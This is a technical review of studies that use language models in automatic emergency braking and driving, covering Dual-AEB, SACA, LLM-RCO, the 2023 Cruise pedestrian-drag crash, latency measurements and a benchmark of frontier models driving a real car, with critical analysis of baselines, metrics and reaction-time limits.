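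Consulting the language model every 0.5 seconds instead of every 2.5 prevented less than one further collision per 100 scenarios and greatly increased the average inference time. At an interval of five seconds, VAD's collision rate rose to 54.23 and its driving score fell to 42.14. Compared with using the rules alone, the collision rate was still slightly better, but the driving score was worse.

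In the 2.5 seconds between calls to the language model, a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres. In the MathWorks simulation, the car stopped only 1.8 seconds after first detecting the child, so the entire emergency could fall between two calls. A fixed timer is therefore a poor way to decide when to call the model. *FASIONAD++* (2025) describes a driving system that instead calls its vision-language model when a faster planner is uncertain, although the system is a planner rather than an emergency brake.

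### Precision and recall on recorded scenes

Open-loop tests show the model's judgement more clearly because they compare each decision with a known answer. *Precision* is the share of the model's emergency-braking decisions that were correct. *Recall* is the share of real emergencies in which it decided to brake. Zhang and colleagues compared two sizes of language model with YOLO-AEB, a brake based on a widely used object detector.

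| Model | MM-AU, real accidents: precision / recall | Bench2Drive, simulation: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-AEB | 26.62% / 38.99% | 56.27% / 67.34% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion parameters | 72.90% / 73.80% | 65.25% / 94.35% |
| Language model, 7 billion parameters | 73.60% / 75.20% | 67.36% / 93.14% |

The improvement on real accidents is large, but the comparison favors the language model, which received a sequence of frames from each clip, while YOLO-AEB received only the last frame. One frame shows where a pedestrian is but not whether they are walking into the road. A better baseline would have tracked objects across frames, as production braking systems do.

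The study has better evidence that describing the scene helps. Without any of the three question sets, the smaller model's recall on MM-AU was 57.62%. Adding the description of the surroundings raised it to 62.54%, the description of critical objects to 68.60%, and the decision questions to 73.80%. The object descriptions also raised precision by almost 13 points. These gains may come more from the extra training information about positions and distances than from any reasoning in words, but they are the study's most direct support for making a model describe what it sees.

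A model with 14 times as many parameters did little better than the small one. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may well be more accurate on these scenes.

About a third of the smaller model's decisions to brake on Bench2Drive were wrong. The model seems to brake too readily, since it also caught 94% of emergencies. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the simulator's expert driver avoids danger so well that some scenes look safe, which makes the model less inclined to brake, but a reluctant model should miss more emergencies. Emergencies made up about a third of the scenes, far more than in normal driving, so the share of false activations on the road would be much higher.

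### Helpful and harmful cancellations

The collision rate combines the effects of good and bad interventions. A net reduction of 5.5 collisions per 100 scenarios could mean that the model prevented 6 and caused 0.5, or that it prevented 20 and caused 14.5. The second system would be unacceptable in a car, but the table would show the same result for both. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model reversed the rule-based decision or what happened afterwards.

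Researchers would need to replay each cancelled brake from the same moment, with the brake left on, to separate harmful cancellations from helpful ones. A cancellation was harmful if the car in the replay stops short of an obstacle it had originally hit, and helpful if the car stops for nothing. Replaying cases of added braking without that braking could likewise show which crashes it prevented.

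Theodoridis and colleagues used a similar comparison in *ReactBench-AD*. They gave each driving model the original scene and an otherwise identical one with an obstacle in the vehicle's path, so any difference between its two plans had to come from the obstacle. They point out that a collision rate alone cannot distinguish a model that ignores a hazard from one that reacts too weakly or too late. In the best case they measured, Alpamayo 1.5 produced an unsafe plan for 62% of standing pedestrians placed two seconds ahead, though it often braked somewhat before hitting them.

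The Dual-AEB figures have the same problem, since hitting an obstacle at 40 km/h and hitting one at 10 km/h each count as one collision. The study uses TTC to trigger the rule-based brake but does not report it as an outcome, so it is unclear whether Dual-AEB reduced near misses. The closed-loop test also does not count unnecessary stops, even though preventing them was one of the main reasons for adding a language model.

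The evidence from a real vehicle is a few recorded cases. In one, a pedestrian suddenly appears, and the model gives an early warning. In another, a conventional brake may mistake an advertisement on a bus for a pedestrian, and Dual-AEB filters out the error. The recordings came from a vehicle fully equipped for autonomous driving, but the researchers describe no trial in which the model controlled its brakes. The cases show that the model can correct such errors, but not how often it does.

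### Later language-model brakes and their rivals

Few researchers have followed Dual-AEB in giving a language model a role in the braking decision. The closest successor is a highway driving system that Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe in *SARAD*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to predict whether a proposed action, such as accelerating, would lead to a collision within two seconds. If the predicted risk is too high, fixed safety rules take over and determine how the car responds, which can include emergency braking.

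Wu and colleagues also tried a conventional predictor based on decision trees. Each simulated drive ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. In the second half of training, drives lasted an average of 24.9 seconds with the language model and 24.4 seconds with the decision trees. The simulator supplied the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so the language model had no images to interpret and little chance to use its supposed advantage. The study reports neither a collision rate nor TTC. Runwal and colleagues, whose model can only add a fail-safe response, have so far tested it on public recordings and say their next step is a trial on a vehicle.

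Other researchers have reversed the roles and let a conventional brake override a language-model driver. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026), a VLA plans the route and speed, and a rule-based brake can only slow the car down. The brake uses its own ready-made object detector to estimate how fast the car is closing on the nearest obstacle in its planned path, and intervenes if stopping would require more than 3 m/s² of deceleration.

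Each version drove through the same 150 simulated scenes twice. The brake reduced the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. In 64% of the frontal collisions without the brake, the VLA's final plan did not slow the car at all. The result is further reason to suspect that a second look at the camera image can help even without a language model. The at-fault counts differed by at most two between runs of the same version, which suggests that repeated simulations can be fairly stable.

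With the brake, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25 in the first set of runs, and three scenes that had previously earned full marks now had an at-fault collision. Hiratsuka and colleagues had tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so it may perform worse on new ones. A language model that could recognise unnecessary braking might reduce the rear-end collisions, but it would have to avoid bringing back the frontal ones.

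*GuardAD* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with a logic-based safety layer that can stop a language-model driver when a pedestrian rushes into the lane. The language model collided in 13 of 20 trials (65%) without the layer and eight of 20 (40%) with it, while a human driver collided in seven of 20 (35%). These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. The researchers also scored the model offline by whether it would have issued a stop command in time.

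Something much simpler than a language model can also check a braking decision. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system in which radar finds a possible obstacle and a camera checks only that part of the image. The system braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three sessions without a threat. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes another safety layer, whose designers decided against vision-language models because they may respond slowly and hallucinate.

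The strongest alternative to a language model comes from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make the braking decision from the recent positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and the road users around it. The network uses no language model and takes no camera images as input. They tested it on 2,000 accident scenarios, with partial credit for reducing the speed of an impact, and on 6,000 safe scenarios that might trigger a false activation. A version trained on 100 million unlabelled driving samples scored 67.8 for safety, compared with 47.5 for Li Auto's rule-based brake, and 97.7 for avoiding unnecessary braking, compared with 96.2. Better use of information the car already has can evidently improve safety and reduce unnecessary braking.

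Li Auto then used real cars to test a version trained on a billion samples. For the first 10 million kilometres, the network ran in *shadow mode*, where the cars logged its decisions without applying the brakes. Experts reviewed every activation and found more than 100 correct ones for each false one. The company later let the network brake in hundreds of thousands of vehicles, over more than a billion kilometres. It reports 35% more distance driven per accident than with the rule-based brake alone. It did not publish the accident counts, and the 100-to-1 ratio leaves out emergencies in which the network failed to react.

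Even so, this is far stronger evidence than exists for any language-model brake. A fleet could also test Dual-AEB in shadow mode, leaving the conventional system in control while logging every brake that the model would have cancelled. Reviewers could then count how many of those cancellations would have led to a crash.

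## What happens when a model replaces an emergency stop with another action?

A language model can cancel an emergency stop or replace it with a swerve, a skid or cautious driving. Researchers have tested at least two systems that replace the stop, and both generally scored better than their baselines. But neither study used a plain emergency stop as a baseline, so the results don't show whether the replacement was safer than stopping.

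### When a straight stop is not the safest action

One reason not to brake hard is a vehicle close behind, like the van in the earlier example. But software that reacts to traffic behind can make mistakes. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) describes how the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

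Sometimes a car doesn't have enough room to stop. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted obstacles half a second ahead of a car, constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22% of scenes from one dataset and 28% from another. Braking alone would have been enough at every longer warning time they tested.

Steering can help when braking comes too late, especially at high speed. A car that accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a* moves a distance *w* to the side in

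*t* = √(2*w*/*a*).

A car accelerating sideways at 8 m/s² takes 0.71 seconds to move 2 metres, whatever its forward speed. The last moment to brake depends on speed, and comes at a TTC of 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.74 seconds at 100 km/h. At 100 km/h, a swerve could therefore still avoid a stationary obstacle for about a second after braking no longer could. Below about 41 km/h, braking can start later than steering and still avoid the obstacle. The formula underestimates the time a swerve needs, because real steering takes time to build up and the car must then straighten out without leaving the road.

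A third argument is that stopping whenever a camera is blocked or fails may leave the car stationary in a junction or a fast lane. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, point out that human drivers with a restricted view often keep driving carefully, using what they can see and remember.

These arguments are sound, but the alternatives require more knowledge than a stop does. A swerve is safe only if the next lane is free, and driving past an area hidden from view is safe only if nothing there is about to enter the car's path.

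### How SACA prepares a manoeuvre in advance

SACA, the system that chooses among eight policies, needs its language model's answer before the emergency begins because the model takes seconds to reply. It starts work when time to collision (TTC) falls below 5.5 seconds. Conventional software estimates where each obstacle could move and what nearby drivers intend to do. SACA then forecasts three likely scenes for when TTC reaches 1.3 seconds.

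SACA describes each forecast in text and compares it with a memory bank of earlier cases. If a stored case is more than 90% similar, SACA adopts that case's policy without further checks. If the similarity is between 70% and 90%, the policy must first pass a rule-based safety check. Below 70%, the language model reasons about the scene with the nearest stored case as a guide, and SACA saves the policy it chooses.

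When the time to collision falls to 1.3 seconds, SACA compares the real scene with its forecasts. If a forecast matches by more than 90%, the car carries out the saved policy. Otherwise, it uses ordinary rule-based emergency braking.

The fallback is useful because the car can still brake conventionally if a reply is late or a forecast is wrong. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a similar safeguard for ships. A vision-language model picks one of several numbered manoeuvres, and the ship holds its position if the reply is invalid or repeated votes produce no majority.

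SACA is more vulnerable when a forecast matches closely but is wrong about one important detail. Two scenes might count as 95% similar when their only difference is a cyclist in the lane the car is about to enter. After such a match, the published procedure has no further check before the car carries out the manoeuvre.

The 1.3-second threshold also suits only moderate speeds. A car that starts braking at 8 m/s² when the TTC is 1.3 seconds can stop before hitting a stationary obstacle from speeds of up to 20.8 m/s (75 km/h). At motorway speed, a fallback that waits until 1.3 seconds would brake too late to avoid the obstacle.

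Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on material from just over 50 collision cases. They compared the fine-tuned model with Grok and the unmodified GPT-4o-mini in an example where a vehicle was following close behind, giving all three the same description and instructions. Grok chose a left lane change with braking, and the unmodified GPT-4o-mini chose a skid. The fine-tuned model chose a right lane change with braking, which the researchers judged correct. All three models recognised the emergency, so a test that scored only the decision to intervene would have passed them all.

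### What the SACA trials measured

The researchers used a full-size electric car but simulated the most dangerous parts of each scenario. At the intersection, the car's camera detected a stationary inflatable car, which the software treated as a truck crossing from the left at 7.5 m/s. On the one-way road, red barriers represented obstacles, and blue ones marked the lane boundaries and the path of a merging vehicle.

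Both scenarios had a version with a collision risk and a version without one, and the researchers tested each method ten times in each case. In the risky version, they calculated a *collision loss* from the energy of the impact, multiplied by an injury factor of 0.41 for a side collision, 0.35 for a frontal one and 0.21 for a rear one. In the safe version, they assigned a *false-trigger loss* of 0.5 for needless braking or a needless lane change and 1 for a needless skid.

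SACA had three baselines: a network that imitates expert drivers, SACA's language model without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model without the conventional predictions of risk and of other drivers' intentions. The table gives the average collision loss, followed by the false-trigger loss. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Intersection | One-way road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of experts | 2.36 / 0.35 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
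| Model without fine-tuning | 1.85 / 0.27 | 1.06 / 0.20 |
| Model without scene predictions | 0.61 / 0.39 | 0.65 / 0 |
| SACA | 0.54 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0 |

For scale, the imitation network hit something at 1.2 m/s (about 4 km/h) in every risky trial on the one-way road, which gave it a loss of 0.49.

Zhao and colleagues report that SACA cut collision loss by 70.8% to 93.4%, but that range excludes the closest comparison, the same model without scene predictions. At the intersection, SACA's collision loss was only 11% lower than that model's. The predictions reduced the loss from false triggers there much more, from 0.39 to 0.05. Much of SACA's ability to avoid false triggers at the intersection therefore seems to come from conventional software that gives the language model an estimate of the scene's risk.

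The study's main weakness is that none of its baselines was a conventional emergency brake. SACA got its best result on the one-way road, where it chose full braking after calculating that the car could stop before the obstacle. At 12 m/s and a time to collision of 1.3 seconds, the obstacle is 15.6 metres away, and a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 9 metres. A conventional brake triggered at the same moment would have done the same thing without a language model, so this result is no evidence for replacing an emergency stop with another action.

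The intersection scenario is the most important test here because SACA chose to skid to the right. In the forecast scene, the car was travelling at 14 m/s and the truck's path crossed its own 16 metres ahead. With the listed tyre grip, full braking would stop the car in about 11 to 13 metres. If the 16 metres was the actual gap, the car could have stopped short of the truck. If it was the distance between the centres of the two vehicles, the gap was about 3 metres shorter, and it is unclear whether the car could have stopped in time. Ten runs with full braking alone would have shown whether it could.

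The scoring also favours the skid. It penalises a hit to the rear about half as much as an equally energetic hit to the side, so the car improves its score by turning its tail towards the truck. This weighting may well reflect the risk to the people inside. However, the published formula has no separate term for a pedestrian, even though a pedestrian near the car was one of the reasons for choosing the skid.

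The results in the table are also limited to SACA's fast runs. The model has 4.2 seconds to reply, between a time to collision (TTC) of 5.5 seconds and one of 1.3 seconds. Its responses averaged 5.7 seconds at the intersection and 5.3 seconds on the one-way road, with minimums of 3.7 and 3.5 seconds. The researchers counted only the runs that finished within 4.2 seconds. In a run with an average response time, the car would have fallen back on ordinary braking.

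The published starting positions at the intersection suggest an even tighter deadline. A truck 55 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s is 3.9 seconds away rather than 5.5, which would leave the model 2.6 seconds.

Some of the average false-trigger losses are also inconsistent with ten trials. Each trial has a loss of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the average should be a multiple of 0.05, but 0.27 and 0.39 are not. The number of counted runs probably differed between methods, perhaps because of the time limit. With so few trials, one more collision or false trigger could noticeably change a result.

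### LLM-RCO: driving on with part of the view hidden

LLM-RCO keeps a car moving when something important is missing from its camera images, rather than choosing a manoeuvre for an imminent collision. Hu and colleagues tested it in the CARLA simulator with two conventional driving networks, TransFuser and InterFuser. A detection program found one kind of object at a time (traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians or bicycles) and blacked it out of the camera images. LLM-RCO then took over the throttle, brake and steering.

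It has four modules. In the *hazard inference* module, a vision-language model estimates from recent video what object the black patch hides and how it is moving. The model also decides whether the car should move or first stop and observe. The *motion planner*, also a language model, turns these outputs into a short series of actions, each with a condition that must hold before the car carries it out.

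The *action condition verifier* checks those conditions with fixed rules. It compares successive images and triggers replanning if the number of black patches changes or they shift too far. It then measures how much of the image the patches and detected road users cover, and treats coverage above 5% as an immediate hazard. Finally, the *safety constraint generator* prompts a language model for limits that suit the weather, light and traffic, and adjusts the driving commands to fit them.

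These limits could weaken an emergency stop. In a published example for a rainy sunset in town, the model set the maximum deceleration at 3 m/s², below UN Regulation 152's minimum for emergency braking. LLM-RCO eases the brake if the car exceeds its deceleration limit. A separate limit adds braking if the stopping distance becomes too long, but the two limits can conflict. Even the planner's strongest command, slowing to a stop, applies only 80% of the full brake.

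CARLA's *driving score* multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an *infraction score*, which starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation. Hu and colleagues used 36 routes and ran each test three times. The car had unlimited time in one setting and 30 minutes, including the language models' response time, in the other. The table shows driving scores without and then with LLM-RCO, in the version that uses GPT-4o-mini throughout.

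| Hidden object | TransFuser, no limit | InterFuser, no limit | TransFuser, 30 minutes | InterFuser, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.18 | 71.30 | 13.52 | 70.62 |
| Traffic lights | 4.88 → 10.97 | 27.44 → 30.70 | 17.89 → 18.58 | 31.43 → 33.43 |
| Stop signs | 2.18 → 2.67 | 21.20 → 21.19 | 5.00 → 8.95 | 32.73 → 33.70 |
| Pedestrians | 0.32 → 1.87 | 15.12 → 19.99 | 7.48 → 9.94 | 16.12 → 18.79 |
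| Bicycles | 6.54 → 9.07 | 36.47 → 41.80 | 6.43 → 26.26 | 31.29 → 32.88 |

LLM-RCO raised the score in 15 of the 16 comparisons, which is unlikely to be pure chance. But InterFuser, by far the better driver, gained at most 2.7 points under the time limit, which is less than its scores varied between runs. It also still scored far lower than it did with nothing hidden.

LLM-RCO produced its largest gain with TransFuser when bicycles were hidden, raising the score to 26.26. Compared with TransFuser alone with the same objects hidden, the infraction score improved from 0.17 to 0.80, while the distance driven fell only slightly. Although 26.26 is almost twice TransFuser's score with an unobstructed view, that comparison is misleading because the car with hidden bicycles covered only a third of the route and had less opportunity to crash.

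The simulator's clock did not count the time the models took to reply, so a pedestrian could not walk in front of the car while a model was replying. A slow reply could still use up the 30 minutes and shorten the route.

### More distance, more infractions

In one case, with traffic lights hidden and a 30-minute limit, TransFuser alone completed 30% of the route with an infraction score of 0.60. Adding LLM-RCO raised completion to 59% but worsened the infraction score to 0.32. The driving score barely changed.

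Hu and colleagues attribute the fall in score to the longer distance, which exposed the car to more risk. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Because penalties multiply, driving 1.94 times as far at the same rate of infractions would reduce a score of 0.60 to about 0.60^1.94, or 0.37. So LLM-RCO drove about as badly per kilometre as the network it replaced. The researchers also excluded red-light violations from the score in this test, although running a red light is the most obvious danger of continuing to drive when the traffic lights are hidden.

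The case for LLM-RCO rests on the faults of emergency stops, but the March 2025 version of the study does not test one. The baseline was TransFuser or InterFuser, which kept driving with part of its view blacked out. Both networks include a rule that forces a stuck car to move, and the researchers left it on. The driving score would also have been a poor way to judge an emergency stop, because a car that stops safely near the start of its route and waits for help scores almost nothing.

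The test also gives LLM-RCO information that a real car would lack. The black patches appear only where the detection program has found an important object, so a patch indicates that something is there. Mud on a real car's lens may hide a pedestrian or an empty pavement.

A similar problem affects the training data. Hu and colleagues found that advanced models often chose to stop when the car could have kept moving, so they fine-tuned a smaller model to correct this. They labelled a scene "move" if CARLA's expert driver, which had full information about the hidden object, did not brake. Training on these labels teaches the model that passing a hidden cyclist was right whenever the cyclist turned out to be harmless, even though a careful driver who could not see the cyclist might have been right to stop.

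### The contribution of the rule-based check

The researchers also added LLM-RCO's modules one at a time, in a test with hidden two-wheelers. TransFuser's driving score was 5.01 without any of them. The motion planner raised it to 9.16, and hazard inference raised it to 15.27. The rule-based condition check brought the largest gain, to 26.50. The safety constraints raised the score only slightly, to 27.08.

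The check worked by preventing infractions. It raised the infraction score from 0.42 to 0.77, although the car covered slightly less of the route. InterFuser scored 31.29 without any override, 30.89 with the two language-model modules alone, and 33.31 when the check was added to them.

This suggests that much of the benefit comes from noticing when a plan has gone out of date. In another of the researchers' experiments, infraction scores dropped sharply when the model could plan many steps ahead, which also suggests this. But these results do not mean that fixed rules could do the whole job, because a failed check sends the problem back to the language model for a new plan, and the researchers did not test the check without the other two modules.

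### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Conventional software can also choose badly between stopping and moving. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2024) released a law firm's investigation of the crash and its aftermath, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

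Cruise's car had almost no chance of avoiding the first impact. The pedestrian landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, the last moment when a brake command could have prevented contact. The car began braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car kept braking and stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

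Cruise had designed its cars to reduce danger and disruption after a crash, often by pulling over out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that whether a car pulled over or stayed put depended on factors such as the severity and location of the impact. In this crash, the software classified a frontal collision as a side collision because it had lost track of the pedestrian as she tumbled, and just before the impact the laser sensors detected only her raised leg. It therefore ordered the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

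The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

A much simpler check finally ended the manoeuvre. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the accumulated difference put the car into a "degraded state" that triggered an immediate stop. Cruise had several such states, with simpler responses for worse faults. A car with a moderate fault could still pull over at the side of the road, but one that completely lost its main driving function was to brake quickly in its own lane. LLM-RCO, by contrast, responds to a loss of sight by making more complicated decisions.

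The recall covered 950 units of Cruise's driverless software. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary after it hit the pedestrian. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) identifies five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, and notes that the car took avoiding action in all five. The agency closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations. The crash shows that substituting another manoeuvre for a stop can cause a second injury when the car has misread the scene, though one crash cannot show how often pulling over does more harm than good.

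A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. A vision-language model might have recognised them where the tracking software failed. To help, it would have needed only the power to keep a stopped car from moving off, not control of the emergency brake. SACA waited an average of 5.7 seconds for an answer, which is far too long before an impact, but a car that has already stopped can usually wait that long.

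## Can a language model decide in time?

If a pedestrian steps out 1.5 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the system has about 0.6 seconds to make the whole decision. Many of the language models that researchers have timed for driving take longer than that, and the speed of the faster ones involves trade-offs.

### Adding delay to the last moment to brake

With no delay, a car must start braking by the time TTC falls to *v*/(2*a*). Now suppose the system takes *d* seconds to turn a sensor reading into a brake command. The car covers *vd* metres at full speed in that time and then needs its normal stopping distance, so the gap at the moment of the reading must be at least

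*vd* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Dividing by *v* gives

TTC needed = *d* + *v*/(2*a*).

Each second of delay therefore adds one second to the warning the car needs, whatever its speed. The table applies the formula at 50 km/h with braking of 8 m/s², so *v*/(2*a*) is 0.87 seconds. In the last column, a pedestrian steps into the car's path 20.8 metres ahead, at a TTC of 1.5 seconds, and stays there.

| Delay | TTC needed | Distance needed | Pedestrian 1.5 seconds ahead |
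|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.97 s | 13.4 m | Car stops 7.4 m short |
| 0.3 s | 1.17 s | 16.2 m | Car stops 4.6 m short |
| 1.2 s | 2.07 s | 28.7 m | Car hits at about 40 km/h |
| 4.9 s | 5.77 s | 80.1 m | Car hits at 50 km/h |

The car can avoid hitting the pedestrian only if the delay is at most 1.5 − 0.87 = 0.63 seconds, so delays of 1.2 and 4.9 seconds are both too long. With a delay of 4.9 seconds, the brake command arrives 3.4 seconds after the impact.

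A slower car has more time to decide. A delay of 1.2 seconds would be short enough below about 17 km/h, while above about 86 km/h even an instant decision would come too late for this pedestrian. The formula leaves out the time the brakes need to build up force, so the real limits are lower. The delay used in the formula should be the longest one likely to occur, because a model that averages 0.5 seconds can sometimes take two.

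### Dual-AEB on two chips

Zhang and colleagues timed Dual-AEB on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and on a Jetson Orin, a much smaller chip suited to vehicles. They also built a shorter version that makes the braking decision without first describing the scene and its objects. TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained networks, shortened the delay in every case.

| Seconds per decision | A100 | A100 with TensorRT | Orin | Orin with TensorRT |
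|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 1.55 | 0.96 | 11.44 | 4.86 |
| Decision only | 0.68 | 0.31 | 3.87 | 1.21 |

Only one of the eight figures, 0.31 seconds, is below the 0.63-second limit, and achieving it requires the data-centre chip. At 0.68 seconds, the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. At 1.21 seconds, the best result on the vehicle chip, it would hit the pedestrian at about 40 km/h.

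The decision-only version may also be less accurate, because it skips the descriptions that helped the full version recognise emergencies. Zhang and colleagues don't report its precision or recall. The collision results came from a server with A100 chips, so they don't show how many collisions Dual-AEB would prevent at the speed of a vehicle's own computer.

With VAD as the driving network, the same study also reports an "average inference time" of 8.10 seconds when the system calls the model every 0.5 seconds, 1.55 seconds when it calls every 2.5 seconds, and 0.80 seconds when it calls every 5 seconds. These figures appear to be totals rather than times per call, because they rise roughly in proportion to the number of calls, and calling a model more often should not make each answer ten times slower. They would fit a model that takes about 1.6 seconds per call, with the total counted over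 every 2.5 seconds of driving: five calls take about 8 seconds, one call takes 1.6, and an average of half a call takes 0.8.

These numbers therefore measure computing load, not delay per decision. But a model that needs 8 seconds of computing for every 2.5 seconds of driving would fall further behind the longer a real car drove. The half-second interval is practical only with several copies of the model or a much faster model.

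### What late commands do to driving

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed driving models on one type of workstation graphics card and then tested what happens when a model misses a deadline. Four traditional driving networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds per plan, while VLAs and world models (networks that learn to predict how a scene will change) took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds. UniAD and VAD, the two networks in the Dual-AEB trials, have no language model but still took 722 and 567 milliseconds.

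In the closed-loop tests, the simulated car repeated its previous command whenever a new plan was late. SimLingo, a VLA that typically takes about 600 milliseconds per inference, completed every route in one simulated town without a collision when it had no deadline. With a 500-millisecond deadline, it covered 48% of the route length and collided on 80% of routes. The result was the same in a second town. In a third town, in fog, it collided on 90% of routes. TCP, a traditional network that takes 63 milliseconds, completed as much of its routes with the deadline as without it.

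ORION, a vision-language-action model that takes about a second per call, missed all 36,000 of its scheduled calls. It had no collisions because it never left the starting point.

Outdated camera images did much less harm than outdated commands. Huang and colleagues froze the cameras at random times, for up to one second or up to three seconds, while the models kept planning with current readings of speed and position. SimLingo still had no collisions. UniAD's collision rate did not change, VAD's rose from 27% to 30% of routes, and TCP's rose from 7% to between 10% and 20%.

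The difference comes from feedback. If the car keeps repeating one command, its steering and acceleration stay fixed and nothing corrects the error. If the acceleration is wrong by 2 m/s², the car is 0.25 metres out of place after half a second and 2.25 metres after 1.5 seconds, because the error grows with the square of the time (½ × 2 × *t*²). A model with an old image but a current position keeps issuing new commands that allow for how far the car has moved since the image was taken. The old image is usually still useful because most roads look much the same a second later.

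The comparison isn't quite even, since the cameras froze only now and then while the deadline applied throughout. More importantly, the cameras froze at random moments, mostly during ordinary driving. If a pedestrian steps out just after the last image, a current speed reading won't reveal them. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that no amount of training can make a model respond to an event that begins after its latest observation, though further training can teach it to predict regular motion during the delay, such as a lorry continuing at a steady speed.

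Feeding old plans to an ordinary controller did not solve the problem either. Of three attempts, one failed to run, one stalled 4% of the way along its first route, and one collided on every route. The controller treated each plan as starting at the car's current position. When a plan arrived late, its first points were already behind the car, so the path folded back on itself.

### From the camera to the finished plan

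Inference time is only part of the delay. Huang and colleagues used a full-size electric van to measure the time from a new camera image to a finished plan. DriveVA, a world model, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan but 1.50 seconds in all, because the van also had to process the image and publish the plan. LTF, a small network with no language model, took 0.06 seconds to compute a plan, but its total delay was more than ten times as long, most of it spent waiting for a side camera's image to arrive.

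The researchers had added these cameras to the van themselves, and a production car would presumably deliver images faster. But adding DriveVA's extra 0.46 seconds to Dual-AEB's best time of 0.31 seconds would give 0.77 seconds, which exceeds the limit for the pedestrian.

Other software on the same computer slowed the models further. With the van's standard programs running, the median inference time of a VLA called ReCogDrive rose from 0.63 to 1.33 seconds, and that of Alpamayo-1.5 rose from 1.34 to 4.53 seconds. Most of the slowdown came from display tools. A delay measured on an idle laboratory computer can therefore be much shorter than the delay in a vehicle.

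The van then drove a 143-metre route at up to 4 m/s (14 km/h), with a safety driver ready to take over. Huang and colleagues had set a limit of 1.2 seconds on the total delay. The two models with the best benchmark scores, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, exceeded this limit and completed none of their ten trips. Three models that stayed within it completed 14 of 15. But ReCogDrive exceeded the limit by only 4 milliseconds, so delay can hardly explain its failures.

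A better test deliberately delayed LTF's plans. With an extra half second of delay, LTF drove normally. With an extra second, it completed all three trips but steered jerkily, and with two extra seconds, it left its lane on both trips. Slow lane-following can evidently tolerate a delay of more than a second. The route included no staged emergency, so the test does not show that emergency braking can tolerate the same delay.

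### Frontier models driving a Corolla

General-purpose models are even slower. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four of them drive a real 2022 Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in an empty car park. To the researchers' knowledge, it is the first benchmark of its kind.

A model could request camera images, set the steering, speed and duration of a movement, or stop the car. The speed limit was 3.5 m/s, and the measured speed stayed below 3 m/s (11 km/h). The car kept following the current command while the model generated the next one. A new command replaced the old one immediately, and if none arrived before the current command ended, the car braked. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake.

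Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation and reviewed its mistakes after each failure. The table shows the median time from a model's previous action, such as requesting an image, to its next movement command. Progress is the share of the course the model completed.

| Model | Median time to command | Progress on each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 4.9 s | 49%, 100% |
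| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.4 s | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12.5 s | 8%, 11%, 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 22.2 s | 9%, 10%, 45% |

Only Astra finished the course, reaching the parking area after 4 minutes and 44 seconds. A person could drive it in well under a minute. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts by braking.

Delay caused some of the failures. By the time one of Astra's commands took effect, the car had typically travelled about 4 metres since the last image the model had received. Grok sent the final command of its second attempt 17 seconds after its last image, and the car rolled 7.4 metres in the meantime. Fable never sent a new command before the previous one ran out, so the car stood still much of the time.

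But response speed does not explain the ranking. Sol was almost as quick as Astra and did worst, while Fable was by far the slowest and came second. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, mainly because the models misjudged which side of a line of cones they should be on. Sol, for instance, wrongly assumed that a cone's colour showed which side of the lane it marked.

Astra succeeded partly by slowing down. After its first attempt, it concluded that it had driven too fast near the bends and cut its requested speeds from 0.7–1.5 m/s to 0.5–0.8 m/s. During a delay of 4.9 seconds, a vehicle travels about 4 metres at 0.8 m/s and about 68 metres at 50 km/h.

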